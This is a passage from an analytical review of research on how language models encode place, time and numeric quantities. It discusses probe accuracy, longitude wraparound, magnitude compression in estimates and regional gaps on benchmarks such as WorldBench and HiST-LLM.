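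This can happen even if the embedding records every position perfectly. Suppose that places lie at even intervals around the equator and that the embedding stores longitude θ as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos θ and sin θ. The best linear prediction of θ from these two numbers is 2 sin θ, in radians. A town at 175 degrees east would come out at 10 degrees east, and R² would be only 0.61. Shorter waves, like those in the embeddings that Karkada and colleagues analyse, improve the fit. With N waves,

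R² = (6/π²) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/N²)

Three waves raise R² to 0.83, but the town at 175 degrees east still appears at about 30 degrees east. Few places on a real list lie near the seam at 180 degrees longitude, so large errors there have little effect on a probe's overall score.

Moving the seam would show how much it affects the errors. If the scale started at 30 degrees west, in the Atlantic, and ran east around the globe, Sydney would be almost exactly in the middle and eastern Brazil would be at one end. Errors in Oceania that came from the seam or the edge should then shrink, and errors in Brazil should grow.

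If the model itself treats longitude as a loop, the seam is a problem only for the probe. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, using text-embedding-004, a Google model that turns a text into a single list of numbers. They divided cities and other populated places with more than 2.5 million page views into three stretches of longitude. For each stretch, they scored every place by its similarity to examples from one end minus its similarity to examples from the other.

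The cities were ordered most accurately on the stretch from Tokyo east to Manhattan, which crosses the seam. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.848 there, so about 92 per cent of pairs were in the right order. It was 0.788 from Manhattan to Budapest and 0.451 from Budapest to Tokyo. Feuerstein and colleagues think that many cities on this last stretch may be too close together to order well.

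This is strong evidence against the simplest flat chart. If the embeddings stored longitude on a straight line from −180 to 180, Sydney would be farther from Manhattan than Tokyo is, and Honolulu would be beyond Manhattan. Only pairs on opposite sides of the Pacific would be in the right order, and these make up at most about half of all pairs, so τ would be around zero or lower.

The score measures whether a city resembles Manhattan more than Tokyo, so it does not show that the map closes into a loop across the Pacific. It could put American cities in order, and Asian ones too, even if the embeddings recorded nothing about how the two sides of the ocean fit together. Feuerstein and colleagues say only that the model may be capturing a circular representation, and they plan to test a circular projection.

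The night sky has the same geometry and allows a more direct test. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven open models unfinished sentences about what lies near each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They predicted each object's position on a sphere from the hidden states, using three coordinates that have no seam. The median error was as low as 12 to 21 degrees in six of the models. They also measured how much each coordinate of a sphere and of a flat chart contributed to the distances between hidden states. The chart's east-west coordinate, which jumps at the seam, contributed nothing.

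Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, reanalysed these hidden states and argue that the states do not form a plain sphere. In five of the seven models, they found finer waves across the sky as well as the three basic coordinates, and these waves are also continuous across the seam. The same test on towns would show whether hidden states join Asia to America across the Pacific or place them at opposite ends, as on a flat map.

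A different way to deal with the seam is to change how the probe counts its misses. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, fitted probes that minimise the distance over the Earth's surface:

distance = 2r · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2) )

Here r is the Earth's radius, φ₁ and φ₂ are the true and predicted latitudes, and Δφ and Δλ are the errors in latitude and longitude. A probe that places Apia at 188 degrees east is no longer penalized, because that is the same meridian as 172 degrees west. On hidden states from the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the new fit separated Chinese cities from Japanese ones, which the usual fit had mixed together.

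Measuring errors as distances also accounts for the shape of the globe. A degree of longitude spans 111 km at the equator but half as much at 60 degrees north, so squared error in degrees exaggerates east-west misses in northern Europe compared with the tropics. If Godey and colleagues had measured errors in kilometres, Europe's advantage over tropical regions would probably have been larger.

### Obscure places in New York

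Gurnee and Tegmark's list for New York City comes from the city's own records, so it contains many truly obscure places, which are rare in lists built from Wikipedia. Its 19,838 entries include schools, churches, bridges and public housing. The table compares the smallest and largest Llama-2 models on this list and on the lists for the world and the United States.

| | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters | Fall in unexplained variation |
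|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.911 | 25% |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.864 | 32% |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 | 18% |

Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. New York had the largest gain in R², but the world probes had little room to improve, and the share of variation left unexplained fell proportionally less for New York (from 0.781 to 0.641) than for either of the other lists.

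These lists differ in geographic area as well as obscurity, and an error of a given distance lowers R² far more within a city than on a world map. If the places in New York had a standard deviation of 10 km in each direction, an R² of 0.36 would mean a typical error of 8 km in each. On a world map where latitudes have a standard deviation of 30 degrees, an R² of 0.911 means a typical error of about 1,000 km. The New York score reflects only position within the city, and text may contain little information about that even for well-known buildings.

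Ambiguous names such as City Hall are probably not the main problem, because stating in the prompt that the place is in New York made little or no difference. A small neural network did worse than the linear probe, with an R² of 0.31 for the largest model, so there is no sign of information that a linear probe would miss. When Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one borough at a time, the largest model's proximity error rose from 0.26 to 0.43, not far from the 0.5 of random guessing. Much of what the probe had found may have been which borough a place was in.

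Newer models also seem to have limited knowledge at this scale. Chu and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B to describe the surroundings of rental properties in Los Angeles and London from their coordinates. Without further training, the gpt-oss and Qwen models scored lower than descriptions picked at random from other listings in the same city, and Gemma scored only slightly higher. However, the scores measure how closely the wording matches the real listing, which favours text from another listing over a correct description in a different style.

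Barenholtz's results allow a comparison of better-known and more obscure places on the same world map. About 11 per cent of the places on the world list have no static embedding for their Wikipedia article, probably in most cases because few other articles link to it. The R² of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 was about 0.9 for places with an article embedding and 0.7 for those without, so the unexplained share of the variance was nearly three times as large for places without one. Pythia-2.8B and the static word embeddings also did worse on these places.

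Llama-2's R² for historical figures' year of death was 0.82 for people with an article embedding and 0.68 for those without. Most of this apparent drop in accuracy for obscure people comes from how R² is calculated. Death years vary less among people without an embedding, with a standard deviation of 396 years instead of 482, which lowers R² even if the errors stay the same. Converting R² into years gives Llama-2 a typical error of about 205 years for people with an embedding and 224 for those without. Pythia's is about 250 years in both groups.

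Barenholtz does not report how widely each group of places is spread. For the two groups' errors to be equal in degrees, the places without an embedding would need a spread only about 60 per cent as wide as that of the places with one. That seems unlikely on a world map, so the errors are probably larger for obscure places.

### Position within a country or a century

A predictor given only each place's country has a higher R² than every Llama-2 probe, although the probes' predictions weakly track the order of places within a country. Barenholtz found a similar pattern in the year of death of historical figures. Over a range of nearly 2,800 years, the median error was 95 years for Llama-2, 133 for Pythia and 175 for GloVe. Within centuries, predicted and true years correlated at no more than 0.12. Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage over static embeddings comes mostly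 from sorting places into the right country and people into the right century.

A weak order within groups does not by itself show that a model records only the group. An error of about a century would swamp the differences within a century in any case. The best linear predictor keeps a fraction R² of each true difference and adds noise with a variance of R²(1 − R²) times that of the true values. If this noise takes no account of borders or centuries, the expected correlation within groups is

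r = √( wR² / (wR² + 1 − R²) )

Here w is the share of the true variation that lies within groups. From Barenholtz's figures, w is about 0.004 for centuries and, within countries, about 0.04 for latitude and 0.03 for longitude.

| | R² | Expected r within groups | Observed r within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of death, Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Year of death, Pythia-2.8B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
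| Year of death, GloVe | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Latitude, Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Latitude, Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Longitude, Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Longitude, Pythia-2.8B | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

For dates, the expected and observed values are almost the same. A continuous but blurred timeline would produce the same weak order within centuries, so this order is not evidence that the models sort people by century. For places, the observed values are clearly lower than expected, so Barenholtz's reading is more plausible there. The true shortfall is probably larger, because the correlation within countries is unaffected by errors that shift a whole country.

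Part of the shortfall comes from the probe. Barenholtz removed from the hidden states everything a linear formula could predict from the country label, then fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe's overall R² was close to zero, but it ordered places within countries much better than the original probe did. For Llama-2, the within-country correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. For Pythia, it rose from 0.20 to 0.47 for latitude and from 0.12 to 0.49 for longitude.

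An ordinary probe gains little from using this information, because about 96 per cent of the variation it has to explain is between countries. The weights that best separate Chile from China need not be those that separate northern from southern Chile. The ordinary probe's placement within countries made its predictions less accurate. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Published maps therefore understate how much small models record about where towns lie within a country.

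Errors also come from matching a name to the right place or person. Averaging the static embeddings of the words in a place's name gave an R² of 0.61 for latitude and 0.66 for longitude. A single embedding for the place's Wikipedia article, trained on the same text by the same method, gave 0.79 for both. For historical figures, the same change raised R² from 0.65 to 0.80 and cut the median error from 150 years to 109. On the same people, Llama-2 had an R² of 0.82 and a median error of 84 years.

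Much of Llama-2's lead over averaged word embeddings on dates may therefore come from recognising whom a name refers to. Article embeddings have an unfair advantage, since somebody has already matched each name to its article and the lists of places come from Wikipedia. Their median error in locating places is still more than three times Llama-2's.

### Withheld continents and periods

Every probe Barenholtz tested failed to place a continent that was missing from its training data, but the errors varied widely between continents, as these medians for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 show.

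| Continent withheld | Median error in latitude (degrees) | Median error in longitude (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| Americas | 26.6 | 152.5 |
| Asia | 6.5 | 70.3 |
| Europe | 34.4 | 23.6 |
| Oceania | 54.4 | 147.8 |
| None (random places) | 3 | 8 |

Text coverage doesn't explain this pattern, because Europe has a larger latitude error than Africa or Asia even though English-language text surely covers it better. Europe is the northernmost region listed, so a probe fitted without it has few examples that far north. Asia is closer to the average latitude and has the smallest error. In longitude, the Americas and Oceania are at opposite extremes, and both have errors of around 150 degrees.

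The jump in longitude from 180 to -180 degrees inflates some of these errors. For Pythia, Barenholtz reports a median longitude error of 181 degrees in Oceania, although no two meridians are more than 180 degrees apart. At least half of the Oceania errors are therefore measured the longer way round the globe.

Dates distinguish the middle of the range from its ends more clearly than coordinates do, because time doesn't wrap around as longitude does. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with roughly equal numbers of people and withheld each in turn. Llama-2's median error was 509 years for people who died by 1150 and 337 years for those who died from 1815 onwards. For the three periods in between, it was 133, 108 and 97 years, compared with 101 years when the withheld people came from all periods. A probe can thus date people within a gap of about two centuries almost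 as accurately as it dates people in general, but it does badly outside the range of its examples.

Gurnee and Tegmark's results agree with this. When they withheld one century at a time, the largest Llama-2's proximity error for historical figures rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. Feuerstein and colleagues found the same limit on a much shorter timeline, using embeddings of news articles from May 2020 to October 2025. Their method could order days between its examples but was unreliable for days before or after them.

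## Large and small quantities, early and late dates

The pull towards the average should also distort weights, distances and populations, which range over many powers of ten. The clearest measurement comes from models' answers to questions rather than from probes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) uses 2.5 million answers collected from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Its main list has 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people have to estimate because they cannot look them up, such as how much coffee is drunk at a conference.

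They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of +1 and an answer ten times too low has an error of −1. Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, a pattern known as magnitude compression. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a line to each model's errors against the logarithm of the true value, the slopes ran from −0.21 to −0.48. The median model's line crossed zero at about 10^6.3, or 2 million. For a model with that crossing point and a slope of −0.35, the line is

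log₁₀(estimate) = log₁₀(true value) − 0.35 · (log₁₀(true value) − 6.3)

| True value | Estimate on the line | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,200 | 32 times too high |
| 10,000 | 64,000 | 6 times too high |
| 1 million | 1.3 million | 1.3 times too high |
| 1 billion | 110 million | 9 times too low |
| 1 trillion | 10 billion | 100 times too low |

Individual answers scattered widely around this line. Depending on the model, only 12 to 34 per cent fell within a factor of about three of the true value, and 30 to 63 per cent were off by more than a factor of 100.

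Averaging 30 answers to the same question reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 per cent. If the answers had missed at random in both directions, averaging would have reduced it by 74 to 79 per cent. In a typical model, about 90 per cent of the variance in errors came from misses common to all its answers to a question. Magnitude compression, as measured by the fitted line, explains a median of only 17 per cent of the variance in this shared error.

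Combining different models does not remove the compression either. All 15 models on average overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion, so no weighted average of their estimates can be accurate at both ends of the range. Even after Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted this trend, the errors of different models on the same questions correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. They list similar training text, the wording of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes.

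A faulty answer key could create some compression by itself. If the key gives a value far too large, a correct estimate counts as an underestimate of a large quantity. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 questions on which the models' answers matched one another but not the key. They could check four independently, and the models' answers were correct in all four cases. Removing all 29 questions lowered the typical shared error by only about 5 per cent, so faults in the key are not the main source of that error.

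### Too compressed or too spread out

Even the best possible linear predictor has an inward trend, so the calibration check described earlier is needed to tell whether these estimates are too compressed. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a line that predicts true values from estimates on nine tenths of the questions and tested it on the rest. The slope was below 1, which means the estimates were too spread out.

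Their published figures allow a rough calculation of how far below. If s is the slope of the errors on the true values and r is the correlation between them, the calibration slope for a least-squares fit is

β = (1 + s) / (1 + 2s + (s/r)²)

The denominator is the variance of the estimates divided by the variance of the true values. For Qwen3-14B, s is −0.358 and r is −0.386, which gives a denominator of 1.14 and a β of 0.56. Its estimates therefore vary slightly more than the true values, even though they tend towards the middle. Across the 15 models, β ranges from 0.26 to 0.60. A few extreme estimates could lower these figures, but Fortuna and Bertalanič still found a slope below 1 when they minimised absolute errors, which limits the influence of outliers.

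The models' answers are spread about as widely as the true values, rather than clustered near the middle, but they are often wrong, and on average a wrong answer about a huge quantity is too small. Raising every large estimate to undo this compression would nevertheless make the answers worse. With a β of 0.56, an estimate four powers of ten above the average should be lowered to a little over two powers of ten above it.

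The models also have a bias that shrinkage does not explain. Half the true values lie between about 60 and 40,000,000, a range whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 50,000. Well-calibrated estimates should change from too high to too low near the average true value, but the typical model's estimates change at 2 million. Its estimate for a quantity of 50,000 would be around 180,000. The recalibration removed this overall bias and reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 2.7 per cent. Errors specific to each question remained, because the formula uses only the estimate and so adjusts a correct answer of 10 billion in the same way as a wrong one.

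Compression was weaker where the models were more accurate. On 500 questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, gpt-oss-20b had a slope of −0.06, compared with −0.25 on the main list, and Qwen3.6-27B had a slope of almost exactly 0, compared with −0.22. These were also the two most accurate models on the Olympiad questions. This roughly fits shrinkage, in which compression disappears as R² approaches 1, although the much less accurate Mistral-7B had a slope of only −0.12. Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off the models' extended reasoning and tested no frontier models, so the strongest current systems may show much less compression.

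### Population, elevation and birth year in hidden states

Fermi questions test estimation. A city's population or a person's birth year, by contrast, may appear many times in a model's training text, and several studies have looked for such values in hidden states. In an early one, *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024), Heinzerling and Inui asked the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 for the values of six properties, each for 1,000 well-known entities. Their probe used partial least squares regression, which finds a few directions in the hidden states that vary strongly with the target and predicts from those alone.

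Heinzerling and Inui trained a probe to predict the model's own answers, whether or not they were correct. R² was 0.91 for birth year, using seven directions out of 5,120. It was at least 0.79 for death year, population, latitude and longitude, but only 0.43 for elevation. These figures are not comparable with those for the maps in earlier sections, because correctly predicting a wrong answer raises R². The low figure for elevation therefore doesn't show that the model gets heights wrong. The model might give erratic answers, or compute the height only after the layer that the probe reads.

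By the earlier formula, a probe this weak should keep only 43 per cent of a height's distance from the average, whatever the cause of the weakness. A town that the model puts 1,000 metres above the average would therefore appear about 430 metres above it.

Heinzerling and Inui also changed the model's hidden states along the directions they had found, and its answers changed too. The unedited model gave the population of Zittau, a town in eastern Germany, as 40,000. Pushing the hidden state towards smaller populations lowered the answer in steps, to 25,000 and eventually 12,000. Pushing it the other way made the answer jump to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world. This is a single example, but it suggests that the top of the model's population scale may consist of a few often-repeated numbers, with little between them and the population of an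 ordinary town.

The way models store numbers may also cause errors. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) gave six models numbers close to successive powers of ten and found the direction along which the hidden states varied most. They then measured how the gaps between neighbouring powers changed along that direction. Each gap would be ten times the previous one if the hidden states recorded plain values, whereas all the gaps would be equal on a logarithmic scale.

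The ratio of each gap to the previous one was 1.05 in Mistral-7B, which is nearly logarithmic, 0.83 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 0.54 in Pythia-2.8B. In Pythia, the step from 100,000 to a million is only about half as long as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. Part of this shrinkage may reflect the length of the numbers, since random strings of letters of matching lengths also lined up by length in Pythia and gave a ratio of 0.53. The ratios also depend on the method used, and partial least squares gave ratios above 1 in every model.

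Logarithmic spacing alone would not cause magnitude compression. A probe can undo a fixed curve, and the same amount of noise would then produce the same percentage error in small and large values, with no bias toward overestimating or underestimating either. If the spacing between large numbers were even tighter than logarithmic, those numbers would be noisier. This could explain some underestimation of large quantities, but not why the models in the estimation study overestimate small ones.

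AlQuabeh and colleagues also tested real entities, keeping only those for which the model answered correctly. These are the rank correlations between the values their probe read and the answers, where 1 means both are in the same order.

| | Birth year | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.03 | 0.62 |

They attribute the larger model's weaker result for population to the figures themselves, which change over time and which writers often round or report inconsistently. They attribute the small model's failure on birth years to the early years, judging from a plot in which the hidden states for those years show no clear order. None of the other studies comes closer to examining the ends of a scale.

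### When one quantity stands in for another

A probe for one property may partly measure another. Large countries tend to have many people, so a probe can score well on area by picking up population. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, using data on several properties of 402 people and 777 places. They used partial correlation, which measures how well a probe's readings follow one property while holding another constant.

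In Llama-3.1-8B, the population probe's readings correlated with population at above 0.7 when area was held constant. The area probe's readings correlated with area at below 0.6 when population was held constant. When Takagi and colleagues applied the area probe to questions about population, its readings correlated with population at above 0.4, even with area held constant. They conclude that population dominates area. Birth year similarly dominated the year a person's career began. In some cases, two properties were more closely linked in the probe's readings than in the real data.

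If a probe's area estimates partly reflect population, they should be too low for Mongolia and too high for Bangladesh. Neither error would be strong evidence of how often people write about the two countries. Mixing in a second property also pulls extreme estimates further toward the average, because an entity at the extreme of one scale is usually less extreme on another. Suppose area and population correlate at 0.5 and a probe weights them equally. Countries with areas 3 standard deviations above average would have populations about 1.5 standard deviations above average, so the probe would typically put their areas at 2.25 standard deviations above average.

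The prompt can also shift the readings. When Takagi and colleagues put solved examples about other entities before each question, the answers moved towards the average of the values in the examples. The effect grew with the number of examples, was stronger in the smaller models, and also appeared in the hidden states. Randomly chosen examples average out near the middle of a scale, so including them could add compression that would not appear with the question alone. Bhandari and colleagues' examples for coordinates were Peoria, Oldham and Plzen, all between 40 and 54 degrees north. Takagi and colleagues did not test coordinates, but if they behave the same way, those examples would have shifted the answers for southern cities north.

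None of these three studies of hidden states reports errors separately for the highest places, the largest cities or the earliest births. Heinzerling and Inui used only popular entities, and AlQuabeh and colleagues excluded incorrect answers. An R² or a rank correlation for the whole list could be high even if the estimates for the top and bottom few per cent were badly wrong.

### Questions about early and recent periods

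For history, more of the evidence is broken down by period, though the questions in the largest study do not ask for dates. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) draws its questions from a databank of some 600 past societies, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. Each question asks whether a feature such as writing was present or absent in a society at a given time, and whether historians have direct evidence or only infer it, which gives four possible answers. The score is balanced accuracy, meaning that accuracy is calculated separately for each correct answer and then averaged, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 25 per cent.

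Seven models scored between 33.6 and 46.0 per cent overall. The table shows four of them in selected periods.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemini-1.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8000–6000 BCE | 55.3 | 40.7 | 47.8 | 46.5 |
| 3500–3000 BCE | 53.5 | 48.6 | 47.0 | 43.4 |
| 2000–1500 BCE | 47.0 | 48.9 | 41.1 | 39.7 |
| 1–500 CE | 45.5 | 46.3 | 42.3 | 40.2 |
| 1500–2000 CE | 38.7 | 39.7 | 36.5 | 35.5 |

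The low scores for 1500 to 2000 CE are the most certain result, since every model's confidence interval is narrow there. The advantage of the earliest periods is less certain. GPT-4-Turbo's interval for 8000 to 6000 BCE runs from 48.0 to 62.5 per cent, and GPT-4o did no better in that period than in modern times. The table omits 10,000 to 8000 BCE because two of the models scored exactly 33.3 per cent, which is what a model would score by always giving the same answer if only three of the four possible answers occurred in the data. The score expected by chance is therefore probably higher for that period than for the others.

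Hauser and colleagues suggest that the models do well on early periods, about which little is known, and struggle with the complexity of later ones. The questions may also be easier for early societies. Nobody had writing or cavalry in 7000 BCE, so a model that knows roughly when such things arose can answer many questions from the date alone, whereas for 1600 CE it has to know the particular society. The regional differences look more like a result of thin coverage. GPT-4-Turbo scored 49.2 per cent for Latin America, 42.6 for Sub-Saharan Africa and 38.0 for Oceania.

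A similar pattern appears over a much shorter span in quiz questions. For *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), Mosolova and Seddah tested 30 open models on 8,640 multiple-choice questions in French, grouped by period.

| Period of the question | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Historical | 61 |
| 1950s–60s | 56 |
| 1970s–80s | 50 |
| 1990s–2000s | 52 |
| 2010s–20s | 49 |
| No particular period | 54 |

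Mosolova and Seddah suggest that encyclopaedias and teaching materials keep repeating older facts, while recent questions often concern news and entertainment that the training text covers less consistently. The subject of a question may therefore matter more than its date. Models averaged 69 per cent on history questions and 46 per cent on music, while guessing would give 25 per cent. A language model assigned the period labels, and human checkers agreed with only about 80 per cent of them.

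Multiple-choice scores probably overstate the models' knowledge in both studies. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026), a comparison of five history benchmarks, reports that performance collapses when questions cover global rather than Western history and when models have to answer in their own words.

A model can give better answers about early periods and still date early people less accurately, because answering that the Romans built aqueducts does not require placing Rome accurately on a timeline. Barenholtz reports an R² of 0.82 for Llama-2 and better-linked historical figures. At that R², a probe would date someone who died 1,000 years before the average death date about 180 years too late. This estimate excludes the much larger errors for periods withheld from training.

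### Famous extremes

The quiz results cast doubt on the idea that extreme values are hard to recover. People write about Mount Everest and Tokyo because they are extreme, so the training text repeatedly states Everest's height and Tokyo's population. There should be very little noise for these names, and so almost no reason to shrink the estimates.

The largest places and features are usually famous and the smallest obscure, though the smallest country is an exception. Estimates for the smallest villages and lowest hills therefore suffer from both rarity in text and extreme values. If fame improves accuracy, models should overestimate the size of small towns more than they underestimate that of large cities. Shrinkage with equal noise everywhere would instead pull estimates toward the middle equally from both ends.

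Early dates may be easier to recover than recent ones. Most people who died in 300 BCE left no trace in writing, and those who still have a Wikipedia page tend to be famous, like Euclid. Barenholtz's results fit this loosely. Death years vary less among the historical figures without an article embedding, as one would expect if less well-known people came more often from the crowded recent centuries.

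How much a place's fame improves accuracy depends on how researchers read out the value. A model asked for the height of Everest can repeat a number it has seen thousands of times. A linear probe uses one set of weights for all mountains, so it may still pull its estimate for Everest towards the average along with the rest. The map would then show the wrong height for Everest even though the model can state the right one.

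This may be why Fermi questions show compression so clearly. Some of the answers may be in the training text, but writers probably repeat few of them as often as the height of Everest. A model therefore usually has to estimate, and a large quantity has little advantage over a small one. By contrast, studies of popular entities include no obscure names for comparison. None of the studies in this section varies fame and size separately.

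Separating the effect of size from the effect of fame would only need a well-chosen list of places. Gyachung Kang, on the border of Nepal and China, is 7,952 metres high, taller than any mountain outside Asia, but few people other than climbers write about it. If height alone causes the errors, a model should underestimate Everest and Gyachung Kang by similar amounts. If fame prevents them, the model should get Everest right and underestimate Gyachung Kang. Cities allow the same comparison. Kinshasa has more people than Paris, but English-language writers mention it far less often, so a model could underestimate its population both because the city is large and because the model has less text about it to learn from.

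## Questions about places put to language models

A probe returns a latitude for every name, even one absent from the model's training data. A model asked for the latitude in words may give an exact answer, a wrong one, a refusal or text with no number in it. Asking the model avoids some of the probe's errors. For example, the places used to train a probe can make its estimate for Sydney too far north. But the model's answer also depends on how it writes numbers and on what else the prompt contains.

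### Coordinates and coastlines on request

Decoupes and Guille asked language models for the coordinates of French towns. The best model, a version of Mistral with 24 billion parameters, missed by an average of 87 km. Conditions were favourable, since the towns are large and France is well documented.

The format of the answers affected the ranking. Decoupes and Guille excluded a model if more than 250 of its 1,000 answers contained no usable coordinates. This rule removed the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, probably because they ran only in a compressed form that stores each parameter in 4 bits. In some answers from smaller models, stray characters cut off the coordinates after the whole degree. Losing the rest of a latitude shifts it by half a degree on average, or about 55 km, even if the model had the town's location exactly right. The missing minus signs on western longitudes would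 cause more error on a world list, where they would misplace locations in the Americas and the western edge of Africa but not in Asia.

Mapping a model's answers can also reveal coastlines without using any place names. Each question gives the latitude and longitude of a point on a grid and asks whether it is on land or water. The point's shade on the map shows how much probability the model gives to *Land* rather than *Water*. With a point every two degrees, the globe takes 16,200 questions.

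The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, puts land everywhere. At 7 billion parameters, smooth blobs appear roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania should be, and the largest models produce recognisable coastlines. Later training can make the map worse. A Qwen model tuned for programming draws a much less accurate map than an ordinary model built on the same base.

Many of these maps show New Zealand as a separate landmass but join Madagascar to Africa. The width of the sea may explain this better than thin coverage of Madagascar does. The channel between Madagascar and the mainland is only about 400 km wide at its narrowest, or two points on the grid, while about 2,000 km of sea separates New Zealand from Australia. The maps also test whether a model can connect bare numbers with land, and a model could fail at this even if it can correctly describe where Madagascar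 is.

### National statistics

For comparisons between countries, most of the evidence comes from facts other than position. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models released in 2023, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama-2, for 11 World Bank statistics on about 200 countries. The statistics included population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per person, and each model received 2,225 questions. For an answer a and a reference value b, the error is

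|a − b| / max(a, b)

Suppose that 40 per cent of a country's people have electricity. An answer of 20 per cent has an error of 20/40, or 0.5, and so does an answer of 80 per cent (40/80). An answer that is too high or too low by a factor of k has an error of 1 − 1/k. A misplaced decimal point gives an error of 0.9, and an answer wrong by a factor of 1,000 has an error only slightly larger, 0.999. Because the error is the same for overestimates and underestimates by the same factor, it cannot show whether models overestimate small values and underestimate large ones.

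The average error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa, about 1.5 times the North American figure. An error of 0.316 means an answer is off by a factor of about 1.5, and an error of 0.461 means it is off by a factor of about 1.9. Sub-Saharan Africa had the largest error of the seven regions in three quarters of the models. The 15 countries with the largest errors were all low-income, and the 15 with the smallest were all high-income.

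The World Bank's North America region contains only the United States, Canada and Bermuda, and Bermuda raises the average. Moayeri and colleagues also calculated medians for all the models except GPT-4, and these are further apart, at 0.19 for North America and 0.46 for Sub-Saharan Africa.

Africa does worse here than on the map that Godey and colleagues made with probes, where it was not among the worst regions. The two tests cover different facts, but the contrast fits the suspicion that Africa's central position makes a probe look more accurate there than it is.

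The prompt accounts for some of the gap. Each question followed a solved example about Switzerland. Takagi and colleagues found that answers drift towards the values in solved examples. Swiss values are usually closer to American values than to Malian ones. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test on the open models with two other example countries.

| Example country | Error, North America | Error, Sub-Saharan Africa | Gap | Ratio |
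|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 0.346 | 0.515 | 0.169 | 1.49 |
| Colombia | 0.356 | 0.485 | 0.129 | 1.36 |
| Mali | 0.379 | 0.466 | 0.087 | 1.23 |

They describe the disparity as slightly smaller with Mali, but it is about half as large in these averages and a third smaller in the medians. This doesn't make Mali the fairer choice, since a model with no information about Niger could score well by copying Mali's values. But the headline ratio of 1.5 comes from a test that gave models a hint only about rich countries.

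Moayeri and colleagues also tested a model from Cohere with and without web search. Search reduced its average error from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. The figures for poor countries were therefore online, and the model could use them once it found them.

### Unreliable figures and unequal questions

Official statistics for poor countries are uncertain, so a model may be marked wrong for disagreeing with a bad estimate. In 2014 Nigeria changed how it calculates GDP, which raised its figure for 2013 by 89 per cent. A model that gave the old figure when the reference was the new one would have an error of 0.47, about the average error for Sub-Saharan Africa.

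Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics change from year to year and differ between organisations. Their reference values are averages over three years, and using a single year instead changes them by 0.056 on average, measured with the same formula. The change is 0.006 for the share of land used for farming and 0.103 for the share of women in parliament. They argue that this volatility affects every country, which is true, but an average over all countries does not show whether the volatility is greater where governments can afford few surveys.

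The error formula puts an upper limit on how much bad reference data could explain. It satisfies the triangle inequality, so the error between two values is never more than the sum of their errors against a third. Replacing the World Bank's figures with better ones therefore cannot change a model's average error by more than the average difference between the two sets. To bring Sub-Saharan Africa's 0.461 down to North America's 0.316, that difference would have to be at least 0.145, about two and a half times the effect of changing the year. A difference that large is conceivable for GDP or unemployment, but hard to believe as an average over all 11 statistics.

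A wrong official figure does not lower a model's score if every source repeats it, because the model learns the same number that the benchmark uses. When sources disagree, the training text contains several figures for one country, each appearing less often. This disagreement is a weakness in the training text as well as a flaw in the scoring.

The same question can also be harder for one country than for another. In rich countries nearly everyone has electricity, so a model can answer 100 per cent without knowing anything about the country. For carbon dioxide emissions, the same miss produces a larger relative error when the true value is small. If a poor country emits 0.2 tonnes per person and the model answers 0.5, the relative error is 0.6, but a miss of 0.3 tonnes for a country that emits 8 tonnes per person gives only 0.04. Moayeri and colleagues single out emissions, renewable energy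 and unemployment as the three statistics driving the disparities. Maternal mortality should have the opposite effect, because the small numbers are in rich countries.

Without a baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the 1.5 reflects information the models have learned. A simple baseline would be to guess the average for a country's income group every time and measure how much better each model does.

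### Lists of facts and American counties

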